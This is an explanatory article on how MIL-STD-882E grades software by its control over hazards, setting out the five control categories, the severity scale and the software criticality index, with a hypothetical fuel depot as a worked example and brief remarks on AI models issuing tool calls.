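# Software control categories and level of rigor for software that commands hazardous functions

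## Why military safety practice grades software by its control over hazards

Software system safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with software that can contribute to an accident, such as code that arms a weapon, steers a vehicle or opens a fuel valve. The United States military's main reference for it is MIL-STD-882E, a standard that the Department of Defense writes into contracts for the systems it buys. Engineers who assess a pump or a relay under this standard estimate how likely an accident is. For software, they instead assess how much control it has over something dangerous and how bad the resulting accident could be. Together, these determine how much analysis and testing the software must receive.

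### Mishaps, hazards and severity

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a mishap as an unintended event or series of events that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is an existing or possible condition that could lead to a mishap.

A hypothetical fuel depot illustrates the difference between a hazard and a mishap. A motor-driven valve lets fuel flow from a storage tank into tanker trucks. When an operator requests a fill, software opens the valve, reads a level sensor in the truck, and closes the valve once the truck is full. If the valve stays open too long, fuel overflows and vapor collects around the truck. The spilled fuel and vapor are the hazard, and a resulting fire that kills the operator would be the mishap.

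Severity is how bad the mishap could be. The standard has four severity categories, and a mishap belongs in a category if it could meet any one of that category's criteria.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible but significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
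| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The monetary column includes cleanup, injury costs, liabilities and expected fines as well as broken equipment. The hypothetical depot fire is Catastrophic because it could kill someone, even if the burnt truck costs less than $100,000. The thresholds are strict, so an accident that sends two people to hospital, with no lasting disability and little damage, is Marginal, but the same accident with three people in hospital is Critical.

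A function is safety-critical if it could contribute to a mishap in the top two severity categories, and safety-related if the mishap would fall in the lower two. "Safety-significant" covers both.

### How hardware gets its risk level

The standard defines risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and the probability that it will happen. Probability has six levels, from Frequent (A), meaning likely to occur often in the life of an item, to Improbable (E) and Eliminated (F). Engineers look up the risk in a matrix of severity and probability.

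| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | No risk left |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | No risk left |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | No risk left |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | No risk left |

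At the constructed depot, a hardware coupling joins the fuel hose to the truck. It can crack and spray fuel that ignites, so the severity is Catastrophic (1). Suppose maintenance records for this type of coupling suggest that such a fire is unlikely, but possible, within the life of one coupling, which is how the standard describes Remote (D). The code is then 1D and the risk level is Serious. A stronger coupling with a better record might justify Improbable (E), which generally means a probability of less than one in a million, and the risk level would fall to Medium. The standard requires a representative of the users to formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, but not a Medium one. Warning signs and training could not move the coupling to level F, which the standard reserves for hazards that have been eliminated.

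The probabilities are coarse even for hardware. In the example figures in the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), an earlier edition known as MIL-STD-882C, the Remote level spans one in a thousand to one in a million. The Department of the Air Force (2026), in the mishap prevention rules for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, points out that a hazard probability is meaningless without a period of exposure, such as an hour of running or a service life. Where nobody has measured a frequency, the 2012 standard lets engineers use the verbal descriptions instead. Still, a hardware engineer can usually look at how other couplings of the same make have performed.

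### Why software has no such record

Section 4.4 of the standard excludes software from this scheme. The Department of Defense holds that an assessment of software cannot rely solely on severity and probability, because determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". Its reasons are that developers generally write software for one application and that engineers cannot estimate software reliability as they do for hardware.

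Metal couplings crack from fatigue, and identical couplings fatigue in much the same way, so the record of some is evidence about how long the rest will last. Software does not wear out, but every copy can have the same fault from the day it is installed. Suppose the valve software at the example depot mishandles level readings that arrive late. The fault has no effect until a reading arrives late, and how often that happens depends on the sensors, wiring and working habits at each site. A clean record at a depot with fast sensors is therefore weak evidence about a depot with slow ones.

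The claim "cannot be based on historical data" is too broad, though. The standard's definition of software includes commercial products and code reused from earlier programs, some of which has been in service for years, and Section 4.4 gives no data to support the claim. The rule is easier to defend on practical grounds. A controller written for a single depot has no meaningful service record. Where a record does exist, it applies to a new site only as far as that site resembles the old one, and supporting a rate like one in a million would take a longer record than most military software ever accumulates.

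Instead of probability, engineers use the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. They grade it with a software control category, a number from 1 for fully autonomous control to 5 for no safety impact. If nothing stands between the valve software and the valve, a fault in the software leads directly to an overflow. If an independent float switch in the truck can cut power to the valve, the same fault causes an overflow only if the switch fails too. Engineers can tell that the first design depends more on the software without knowing how often the software fails. They can also determine the degree of control from a design before anyone has written code, which is when they need to plan the work.

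The drawback is that control and severity don't measure how likely the mishap is. They determine how much work a program must do on the software, and a function that requires the most work may turn out to have almost no faults.

### Two processes side by side

That work is one of two processes that paragraph 4.4.1 of MIL-STD-882E describes as essential. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), the standard's companion volume for software, has a section on planning for these "two distinct processes", one for hazard analysis and one for assurance.

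Hazard analysis looks for the specific ways software could cause a mishap. In the depot example, an analyst would start from the fire and work backward. The truck overflowed because the valve stayed open, the software left it open because the level reading never reached "full", and the reading had frozen because the sensor had stopped sending data. From this chain, the analyst can derive a specific requirement, such as that the software must close the valve if no fresh reading arrives within two seconds, and a test that unplugs the sensor to check that the valve closes.

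In software assurance, the team analyzes and verifies the software whatever the hazard analysis has found. The level of rigor sets the depth and breadth of this work, and it depends on how much control the software has over the valve and how severe a resulting mishap could be. Reviewers might discover that one module counts in liters and another in gallons, a mistake that nobody had listed as a cause of a hazard.

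Neither process can replace the other. Assurance builds confidence that the software meets its requirements, but if those requirements don't cover a frozen sensor, software that meets all of them will still overfill the truck when the sensor freezes. Hazard analysis covers only the causes that somebody thought of. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, a body drawn from the military services, put the same two elements first in their guide: software built with enough rigor to justify confidence in it, and safety requirements aimed at the specific software causes of known hazards.

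### The documents and their force

The reasoning in section 4.4 of the 2012 standard appears almost word for word in the 1993 edition, along with an early set of control categories numbered I to IV. But the Department of Defense put it in Appendix A, and the appendices of that edition generally did not bind contractors. The office buying a system could make parts of Appendices B and C binding by contract, but the software method was in neither. The 1993 text also *recommended* another approach rather than requiring it, and only for the *initial* assessment of software risk. The 2012 text drops "initial" and says that another approach "shall be used".

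The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), or MIL-STD-882D, came between the two. It applied what officials called acquisition reform, an effort to strip detailed instructions out of military purchasing. The detailed task descriptions moved to a separate reference collection, and only section 4 applied by default. The edition's four tables dealt with severity, probability and risk, and none graded software by its control over hazards. During those years, engineers could find guidance on software in the handbook, which first appeared in December 1999. Its August 2010 revision has sections on a software criticality matrix and on levels of rigor, both of which the standard made compulsory two years later.

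MIL-STD-882E followed on 11 May 2012. It binds a contractor only through a contract. If the contract names the standard without listing particular tasks, the contractor must still follow section 3, which holds the definitions, and section 4, which holds the general requirements. The software tables are in section 4, so they apply even then. A program may use its own tables only if the relevant military department or agency has formally approved them. The Department of the Air Force uses tailored tables at Arnold, where it letters the software categories A to E. A Serious hardware risk there counts as Medium, which a group or division commander can accept, while a Serious software risk counts as High and goes to the commander of the whole complex.

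Appendix B of MIL-STD-882E, which covers software safety engineering, is optional guidance. The handbook is, in effect, optional too. The standard lists it as a reference document and refers engineers to it for advice on carrying out the required analyses, but the standard prevails where the two conflict.

That left a gap, because a contract needs tasks and deliverables that the buyer can enforce, and a handbook of advice doesn't provide them. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) is meant to fill it with thirteen process tasks and a table of activities for each level of rigor. These tasks are binding only if they are written into a contract, and the buyer and developer may tailor the table if both agree. The current version, Revision B of 14 March 2018, came out ahead of schedule after the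 Navy asked Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to review the previous one. Most of the resulting changes concern the analysis of code.

### What has changed since 2012

The software tables of 2012 almost certainly still stand. The Department of Defense confirmed the standard as still valid in February 2022, in *MIL-STD-882 Revision E Notice 1* (2022), and issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023 to bring the protection of civilians into safety reviews. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, listed the edits: a definition of civilian harm, a new example among the requirements that a program must identify, updated policy references, and clearer wording in sections 4.1 and 4.2. Her list does not mention section 4.4 or the software tables. She described some of the edits only as minor, so the list alone does not quite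 settle the matter, but the Arnold rules of May 2026 work from Change 1 and still describe its software categories as running from 1 to 5.

A larger revision has been under discussion since 2021, when the Department chartered a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from industry. Federal policy favors industry standards where they are suitable. The group identified 31 candidates and judged only one worth a full evaluation, GEIA-STD-0010 from the engineering society SAE International. It rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because the risk matrix was not mandatory and the language would not bind a contractor. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, reported that a technical team had since compiled a list of 62 gaps in the current standard. The briefing does not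 include the list, so it does not show how many of the gaps concern software. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, was to follow only if the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. MIL-STD-882G would come after that.

No 882F seems to have appeared. In June 2026 the commercial catalog GlobalSpec still marked Change 1, which it lists as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the most current edition. It gave the 2010 Department of Defense handbook the same status. In August 2026 AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing, also listed Change 1 as the standard in use.

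The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* web page lists autonomous systems and artificial intelligence among the reasons the discipline has to develop further. The AI systems discussed here are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behavior comes from numerical values set during training on large amounts of data, not from rules a programmer wrote. A model cannot move a valve on its own, but it can produce a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or operating a device. The harness is the conventional software around the model that passes it inputs and executes, checks or refuses its tool calls. If a model were in charge of filling trucks at the constructed depot, it would write a request to open the valve, and the harness would send the signal to the motor.

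## The five software control categories

How much control software has over a valve depends on both the code and what surrounds it, such as cutoff switches, alarms and operators. Table IV of MIL-STD-882E defines the five software control categories. Engineers assign a category to each software function, so one program can contain functions in several categories.

A function is a single job that the software does. Whitford (2015), in *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial*, recommends naming each function with a verb and an object and keeping it to a workable size. He considers "arm the missile booster" about the right size, a whole missile engagement too broad, and closing one relay too narrow.

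Some of the clauses in Table IV cover software that commands hardware, and others cover software that gives people information.

| Category | Name | Software that commands hardware | Software that supplies information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls the hardware, and no control entity can detect a fault and intervene as planned | No clause |
| 2 | Semi-Autonomous | Controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | Displays information on which an operator must act at once |
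| 3 | Redundant Fault Tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | Supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
| 4 | Influential | No clause | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses but need not act on to avoid a mishap |
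| 5 | No Safety Impact | Has no authority over safety-significant hardware | Neither provides nor carries safety-significant data |

A control entity is anything, often a human operator, that can intervene in a software command or complete it. Safeguards are redundant when there is more than one and any one of them would be enough.

### One fuel valve in every category

The hypothetical fuel depot can illustrate all five categories with a few changes to its design. Fuel flows into the truck at 1,000 liters a minute. The truck's tank can hold 300 liters above the "full" mark, so if the valve stays open, the tank overflows 18 seconds after the fuel passes the mark. Overfilling has a severity of Catastrophic however the depot controls the flow.

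Suppose first that the software opens and closes the valve by itself and nothing else can stop the flow. If the level reading freezes below "full", the tank overflows. This software is in category 1, Autonomous, which covers control "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention by a control entity". An emergency stop button two minutes' walk away doesn't change the category, because nobody could reach it in 18 seconds. The chance that a driver might see the fuel rising and pull out a cable doesn't change it either, because "predetermined" most naturally means that somebody planned in advance both how to notice the fault and how to act on it.

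Adding a float switch with its own wire to the valve's power supply moves the function from category 1 to category 2, Semi-Autonomous. The switch sits inside the truck's tank, 100 liters above the "full" mark. The rising fuel trips it six seconds after passing the mark, the valve loses power, and a spring closes the valve within another five seconds. The software still controls the valve, but an independent mechanism has time to prevent the overflow. The separate wire is essential because if the switch only signaled the software to close the valve, a crash would disable both the normal shutoff and the backup, and the function would be back in category 1.

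Category 2 also includes software that controls nothing. If the tank had a hand valve instead of the motor-driven valve, the software might only show the fuel level and sound an alarm at "full". The operator would then have 18 seconds to close the valve. The operator relies on the display to know when to close it, so if the display freezes, the alarm never sounds and the tank overflows. The display is category 2 because the operator must respond to it immediately with a predetermined action, and because a failure or even a delay in the software would allow the mishap.

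Software that issues commands falls into Category 3, Redundant Fault Tolerant, only if a control entity must complete the command and each defined hazardous condition has redundant, independent safeguards. At the constructed depot, suppose fuel flows only while the software requests it and the operator squeezes a spring-loaded handle. Two more devices guard against overfilling, the float switch and a mechanical meter that stops the flow after a preset volume. Fuel could also pour out of an unattached hose, and that condition needs two safeguards of its own. A seal in the hose end opens only when the hose is on a truck, and an electrical contact cuts power to the valve when it isn't. Without these, the software would not qualify for Category 3, because only overfilling would have redundant safeguards.

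A key that the operator turns once at the start would be a poor substitute for the handle. The key would complete the command to open the valve, so the software couldn't start the flow unexpectedly, but it wouldn't stop the flow if the software later failed to close the valve. For this reason, Whitford notes that a function's control category may depend on how the function fails.

For software that supplies information, category 3 requires "several" safeguards. The earlier system with the hand valve and display could add a mechanical gauge on the truck, a separate alarm with its own sensor, and a float that automatically blocks the fill pipe. The screen still shows safety-critical information, but if it freezes, the tank won't overflow unless the float fails and the operator misses both the gauge and the alarm.

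Category 4, Influential, is for software that produces information an operator uses but doesn't have to act on to avoid a mishap. For example, software might estimate how full a tray is with fuel dripping from the hose coupling, so that the operator can pick a convenient time to empty it. If the operator ignores the estimate, a drain prevents the tray from overflowing, and even a spill would require only a small cleanup.

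Software that prints the depot's monthly invoices is category 5, No Safety Impact. It doesn't command safety-significant hardware or provide safety-significant information. Category 5 also excludes software that transports safety-significant or time-sensitive data. This rules out a network relay that carries readings from the truck's level sensor to the valve software, even though the relay makes no decisions and shows nothing to anyone. If the relay delivers its readings 20 seconds late, the tank overflows before the "full" reading arrives.

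Table IV excludes the relay from category 5, but categories 1 to 4 have no clause for software that only carries data. The relay is best classified by the command or display that depends on it. If nothing else can stop the flow, a fault in the relay causes an overflow as directly as a fault in the valve software, so the relay belongs in category 1 too.

### An order for the questions

Table IV describes the categories but doesn't include a procedure for choosing among them. An engineer can create a procedure by putting the table's conditions in order and checking each in turn for one function and one way that function can fail.

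1. Does the function command safety-significant hardware, provide safety-significant information, or carry safety-significant or time-sensitive data? If it does none of these, it is category 5. If it only carries data, classify it with the command or display that depends on the data.
2. Does it command hardware or inform people? If it informs people, go to question 7.
3. If the software fails, is there time for a planned response to detect the failure and prevent the mishap? If not, it is category 1.
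4. Is the safeguard behind that response independent of the software? If not, it is category 1.
5. Must a control entity complete the command before the hardware acts? If not, it is category 2.
6. Does each hazardous condition have redundant, independent safeguards? If so, it is category 3. If not, category 2 is the cautious choice, because no clause describes this combination.
7. Must the operator act on the information to avoid a mishap? If not, and the possible mishap is only Marginal or Negligible, it is category 4. Otherwise, continue.
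8. Does each hazardous condition have several redundant, independent safeguards? If so, it is category 3. If not, it is category 2.

For commands, this order means developers assume the software has full control unless they can show otherwise. Whitford also advises engineers to justify any claim that the software has less than full control. To claim category 2, they must document how each failure is detected and which independent mechanism then controls the hazard. To claim category 3, they must list the redundancies and explain how these deal with every safety-significant type of failure.

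Independence is the easiest of these conditions to get wrong. Running the same valve program on two computers protects against the failure of one computer, but any mistake in the program is on both. Whitford's example of redundancy in software is the Boeing 777, whose primary flight software runs in three similar channels. Each channel has three dissimilar "lanes" written in different programming languages, so a mistake in one lane is less likely to appear in the others.

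### Checking the answer with a fault tree

Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, proposes checking the chosen category numerically with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Smith sets the probability of software failure to 1 and calculates the resulting probability of the accident. His nominal failure probabilities are one in 10,000 for each piece of hardware and one in 1,000 for each operator action.

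A function is category 1 if an accident is certain once the software fails. Smith assigns category 2 when the probability of an accident after a software failure is between one in 1,000 and one in 100 million, and category 3 when it is between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. He draws no trees for categories 4 and 5 because he takes both to mean that a software failure leads to no mishap. By his figures, the hypothetical valve backed up only by a float switch would overflow in one of every 10,000 software failures, and the display backed up only by an operator would lead to an overflow in one of every 1,000. Both are therefore category 2, which matches the wording of Table IV.

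Smith then tried the method on a larger tree for a fictitious launching system. When he assumed the software always failed, the probability of an inadvertent launch was about one in a million, so he rated the software category 2. When he lowered the probability of software failure to 0.1, the rating changed to category 3. The second rating shouldn't count, because a control category describes how much depends on the software, and that doesn't change when someone assumes the software is more reliable.

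The check is useful for finding a missing safeguard but much less useful for telling category 2 from category 3. Smith's example trees for software that commands hardware are identical in the two categories. Each has one software failure and two hardware failures and gives a probability of one in 100 million, which is exactly the boundary between his ranges. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the hardware failures, which is correct only if the devices fail independently. If cold weather can jam both the float switch and the meter at the constructed depot, the real probability could be far higher. Smith also left out safeguards that are themselves software, which he acknowledged could affect his conclusions.

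### Where the wording is unclear

The standard's list of mandatory definitions has no entry for "control entity", and the display clause in category 2 uses another term, "operator entity". If a control entity must be a person, the hypothetical valve with the float switch fits both category 1, because no person can intervene in time, and category 2, because an independent safety mechanism can. If a device can be a control entity, the valve fits only category 2.

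Smith seems to take the broader view, since in his breakdown of category 1 the absence of a control entity rules out hardware safeguards as well as operators. The history of the wording supports him, because the 1993 version of the command clause in category 3 required "human action" where the current one requires a control entity. But under the broader reading, a developer could argue that a second piece of software is the control entity that completes the commands of the first, and Table IV does not rule this out.

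A different problem arises when a person completes the command but there are no redundant safeguards. Suppose the hypothetical depot had the spring-loaded handle but no float switch or meter. The design wouldn't qualify for Category 3, which requires redundant safeguards. Category 2 requires "independent safety mechanisms", and it is debatable whether an operator's hand is one.

The two practitioners emphasize the redundancy. Whitford's requirements for claiming category 3 don't mention the completing action. Smith lists it in his breakdown but asks whether it counts as a failure when the software has failed to issue the right command, and then leaves it out of his tree. On this evidence, human completion alone does not justify category 3. Category 2 is defensible if the operator has time to stop and an independent way of noticing that the command is wrong. If an operator keeps squeezing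 the handle because a frozen screen shows a half-empty tank, that independent check is missing and the function is closer to category 1. The same question arises when a person approves an AI model's commands.

The standard also does not specify how many safeguards categories 2 and 3 require. Smith reads the plural "mechanisms" in category 2 as at least two and "several" in category 3 as at least three. Under a strict reading of the plural, a single float switch would not be enough for category 2, but Smith's own probability ranges would put it there.

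The standard's definition of category 4 (Influential) conflicts with its matrix of control categories and severity. The category covers information "of a safety-related nature", which by definition means Marginal or Negligible severity, but the matrix also has category 4 entries in the Catastrophic and Critical columns. Whitford and Smith both follow the definition. Whitford adds a note under the matrix that Influential applies only to safety-related information, and Smith says the category implies Marginal or Negligible severity. If they are right, the Catastrophic and Critical entries for category 4 have no use.

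The alternative is to read "safety-related" in its everyday sense, as having to do with safety. Suppose that at the constructed depot, hardware alone shuts off the flow and a screen shows the fuel level for convenience. The operator doesn't have to act on the level, which fits category 4's description of information, but the level concerns a fatal hazard. On this reading, the screen is category 4 with Catastrophic severity, and the matrix entry makes sense.

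The stricter reading also leaves some software without a category. Suppose software at the example depot reports once a week on the cable that drains static electricity from the trucks, and nobody checks the cable otherwise. If the software misses a break in the cable, a spark could ignite fuel vapor and kill someone. The information is safety-critical, which rules out category 4, and there are no redundant safeguards, which rules out category 3. Category 2 is the nearest fit, but it is for displays that require an immediate response, which a weekly report does not. The order of questions above still leads to category 2, which seems right for safety-critical information with no backup.

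The notes under the first two categories also bring in complexity. The note in parentheses under category 1 includes complex functions with interacting parallel processors and multiple interfaces, while the one under category 2 mentions moderately complex functions with "no parallel processing, or few interfaces". An ordinary processor can now run several tasks in parallel, so this wording could put the valve software in the constructed example into category 1 even with a float switch as a backup. Conversely, a simple ten-line program is still autonomous if nobody can override it.

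Practitioners disagree about how much complexity should count. The guide from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities lists it with autonomy and command authority as a basis for choosing the category. NAVAIR (2021), the Navy's aviation systems command, describes the category as a number based on the software's "level of autonomy". The standard's definition of a control category includes autonomy, command and control authority, and redundant fault tolerance, but not complexity. It makes more sense to treat the notes as descriptions of typical cases, since both begin with "This definition includes". Complexity still matters in practice, because the more complicated a function is, the harder it is to show that a safeguard catches all of its failures.

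The assumption in the category 2 note on displays, that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response, may be a mistake. Taken literally, it describes an operator at the constructed depot who needs 25 seconds to close the hand valve and has only 18, so the tank overflows whether or not the display works. The drafters may have meant the reverse, that the response fits within the time available, or only that there is no time to spare.

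A program can seek approval for tailored definitions to resolve these uncertainties. For example, the buyer and developer could agree at the start on whether a device counts as a control entity.

### What changed from the 1993 categories

MIL-STD-882C, the 1993 edition, defined the categories more briefly. The *Software System Safety Handbook* of 1999 reproduces those definitions, and most of their clauses reappear in recognizable form in Table IV.

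| 1993 category | Software it covered | What changed by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Autonomous control with no possibility of intervention | Category 1 refers to "predetermined safe detection and intervention" |
| IIa | Control that leaves time for independent safety systems to intervene, though those systems are not adequate by themselves | Category 2 no longer calls them inadequate, but its note says they "can partially mitigate" |
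| IIb | A display that requires immediate operator action | Category 2 adds that the action is predetermined and that a delay counts as a failure |
| IIIa | Commands that need human action to complete, with several redundant, independent safety measures | Category 3 replaces the human with a control entity and drops "several" |
| IIIb | Safety-critical information for safety-critical decisions, with several redundant, independent safety measures | Category 3 keeps almost the same wording |
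| IV | No control over safety-critical hardware and no safety-critical information | Two categories, 4 and 5, take its place |

The split of category IV matters most for software at the edge of a system. Under the 1993 wording, the hypothetical depot's tray estimate and its invoice program would both have been category IV. A developer could have put the network relay there too, arguing that it controls no hardware and only passes on information from elsewhere. Category 5's clause about transporting data now rules out that argument.

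The conflict over category 4 may also date from this period. The 1993 matrix had a Catastrophic entry for category IV, although that software supposedly didn't control safety-critical hardware or provide safety-critical information. The notes about complexity are newer, since the 1993 categories had none.

The 1999 handbook presented these categories alongside the levels in DO-178B, a software standard for civil aviation. Those levels, A to E, depend on how severely a software failure would affect the aircraft. They don't separately grade how much control the software has, so a display and an autonomous controller get the same level if their failures would be equally severe.

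Most of the current wording dates from the revised handbook of 2010, in which the Department of Defense introduced new category definitions for programs that include unmanned systems and systems of systems (sets of connected systems that together provide a capability). The Department described the definitions as a blend of the historical definitions, contributions from older systems and lessons learned. Smith (2012) reported in *Software System Safety Process in 882E* that Table IV has the same definitions as the handbook, and that the standard's software section also drew on a 2008 NATO guide to munitions software. A plausible motive for changing "human action" to "control entity" is that a device on board an unmanned system may have to do what a crew member once did, though the Department's account of the new definitions doesn't mention this.

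The 2010 handbook also warned against limiting the term "safety-critical" to single points of failure, as some programs had done. A single point of failure is a function whose failure alone causes a mishap. The Department objected that a function that is not a single point of failure in its own system may become one in the larger system of systems. Joint review boards often rejected the narrower definition of "safety-critical".

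Under a related rule in MIL-STD-882E, when older software becomes part of a system of systems, engineers should reassess all of its control categories and check its interfaces for ways it could contribute to a mishap in the larger system. Suppose the constructed depot's invoice program has been category 5 for ten years. Then a new central system begins to read its delivery totals, uses them to calculate how much room is left in the storage tank, and refills the tank by pipeline. The invoice program hasn't changed, but category 5 no longer fits because a wrong total could now make the tank overflow.

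## How control category and severity set the criticality index

Engineers find a function's software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5, by looking up the function's control category and the severity of its possible mishap in a matrix. Functions with index 1 get the most analysis and testing. Before using the matrix, engineers do a functional hazard analysis to identify the system's functions and the harm each one could do.

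### From a list of functions to a severity

A functional hazard analysis lists a system's functions, the ways each can fail, and how severe the consequences would be. MIL-STD-882E describes it in Task 208, which a contractor has to perform only if the contract names it. The matrix that sets the criticality index is in the mandatory part of the standard, so a contractor without Task 208 still has to assign an index but must identify the functions some other way. According to the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, though, virtually every safety review authority expects to see the analysis. Civil aviation uses an analysis of the same name mainly to find hazards, while the military version also has to trace each hazardous function to the software that performs it.

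The guide sets out the analysis in a nine-column worksheet. In the first column, analysts break the system into physical parts, or into functions if the design does not have physical parts yet. In the constructed fuel depot example, the parts would include the valve and its motor, the valve controller, the level sensor and the office computer.

The second column lists what each part does. Analysts first write down what they think the system can do, then compare their list with the specification, and finally read the hardware manuals for functions that appear in neither. Commercial products are a common source of such functions. Suppose the depot's valve controller came from a catalog and has a test mode that opens the valve for 30 seconds so that installers can check the motor. The depot's specification doesn't mention this mode, but at 1,000 liters a minute, a test would spill 500 liters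 onto the ground if the hose weren't connected to a truck. The guide advises analysts to keep a list of unwanted functions. The system must either be unable to perform them or have an interlock, which is a device or logic that blocks a hazardous action unless set conditions hold.

For the next three columns, analysts consider four ways each function can fail: it can not happen, malfunction, happen out of sequence, or happen at the wrong time. They record the consequence and severity of each failure. Here are the results for two functions of the constructed depot, before anyone has added safeguards.

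| Function | Failure | Consequence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve at "full" | Doesn't happen | The tank overflows and the vapor ignites | Catastrophic |
| | Malfunctions and closes the valve halfway | The tank overflows more slowly, with the same fire | Catastrophic |
| | Out of sequence, before the valve opens | The valve then opens and no command to close it follows | Catastrophic |
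| | Too late | The tank overflows 18 seconds after "full" | Catastrophic |
| | Too early | The truck leaves partly filled | No mishap |
| Open the valve on request | Doesn't happen | The truck waits | No mishap |
| | Malfunctions and opens the valve with no request | Fuel pours from an unattached hose and the vapor ignites | Catastrophic |
| | Out of sequence, before the hose is on the truck | Same spill and fire | Catastrophic |
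| | Too late | The operator has given up and removed the hose, with the same spill and fire | Catastrophic |

Each function takes the worst severity in its rows, so both of these are Catastrophic even though some of their failures are harmless. The severity is "unmitigated", meaning analysts ignore safeguards such as a float switch when they assign it. The control category already accounts for the switch, so lowering the severity as well would count it twice.

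Analysts can leave out far-fetched chains of events, because the joint *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* of 2010 calls for the worst *credible* consequence. Task 208 also calls for a probability, and the Joint Services guide suggests adding a column for it if the program requires one. That probability helps managers judge the hazard as a whole, but it is not used to set the index.

The sixth column marks the safety-significant functions, and the seventh and eighth list the classification and the part of the software that performs the function. Under the guide, analysts locate the software before they classify it, because the structure of the code can affect the control category. At the constructed depot, this step would link the network relay to the command to close the valve.

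In the last column, analysts write requirements that would prevent the failures or limit their effects. For the opening function, a requirement might be that the software must not open the valve until an electrical contact confirms that the hose is on a truck. These requirements go into the system and software specifications. Analysts have to update the worksheet whenever the design changes, since a new safeguard or connection can change the classification.

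### Reading the matrix

Table V of MIL-STD-882E gives the index for each combination of control category and severity.

| Control category | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-Autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No Safety Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

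Index 1 requires the program to analyze everything from the requirements down to the code, index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. Recording an index of 5 is still useful because it shows that a safety engineer assessed the function.

Categories 1 and 2 differ only in the Critical column. A Catastrophic function has index 1 in both, so adding an independent backup doesn't reduce the required work. Suppose instead that the example depot handled a heavy oil that wouldn't catch fire, and the worst result of an overflow was significant but reversible damage to a stream. The severity would then be Critical, and adding the float switch would change the index from 1 to 2.

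A Catastrophic function gets index 2 only in category 3 and index 3 only in category 4. It never gets index 4, and it is excluded from safety work only in category 5.

The largest jump between neighboring severities is in category 1, where the index goes from 1 for Critical to 3 for Marginal. The difference between those severities can be whether three people are hospitalized instead of two, and for autonomous software that can determine whether the program has to analyze the design and the code. In the Negligible column, the index is the same for categories 1 through 4 and changes only at category 5. Section 4.4 of the standard doesn't explain how these numbers were derived, so they are best understood as a policy about where to put effort.

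The designs and functions of the constructed depot come out as follows.

| Constructed design or function | Control category | Severity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve software with no backup | 1 | Catastrophic | 1 |
| Relay that carries level readings to that software | 1 | Catastrophic | 1 |
| Valve software with an independent float switch | 2 | Catastrophic | 1 |
| Display and alarm for an operator with a hand valve | 2 | Catastrophic | 1 |
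| Weekly report on the static cable, with no other check | 2 | Catastrophic | 1 |
| Valve software with a spring-loaded handle, float switch, meter and two hose safeguards | 3 | Catastrophic | 2 |
| Display backed by a gauge, a second alarm and an automatic float | 3 | Catastrophic | 2 |
| Estimate of fuel in the drip tray | 4 | Negligible | 4 |
| Invoice program | 5 | None | 5 |

The row for the float switch applies to closing the valve. The switch can't detect fuel pouring from an unattached hose, so the opening function stays in category 1 and its index is also 1.

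The dispute over category 4 also affects the index of the screen that shows the fuel level only for convenience. If category 4 can include information about a fatal hazard, the screen has index 3. If it can't, the screen moves up to category 3 (index 2) or category 2 (index 1), depending on how much redundancy the hardware has.

### Why index 1 is not a high risk

The criticality index does not reflect how likely a mishap is, and MIL-STD-882E warns that it is "not an assessment of risk". Index 1 is easy to misread as "very dangerous" because the matrix looks much like the one for hardware risk.

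Two of the depot designs have index 1, but one is far safer than the other. With no backup, the tank overflows every time the software fails to close the valve. With the float switch, it overflows in about one of every 10,000 such failures, by Smith's figures.

Appendix B of the standard explains that a low index calls for more resources to analyze and test the software and its interaction with the system. It doesn't mean that the design is unacceptable. Engineers assess the software's contribution to risk later, using the results of the analysis and testing.

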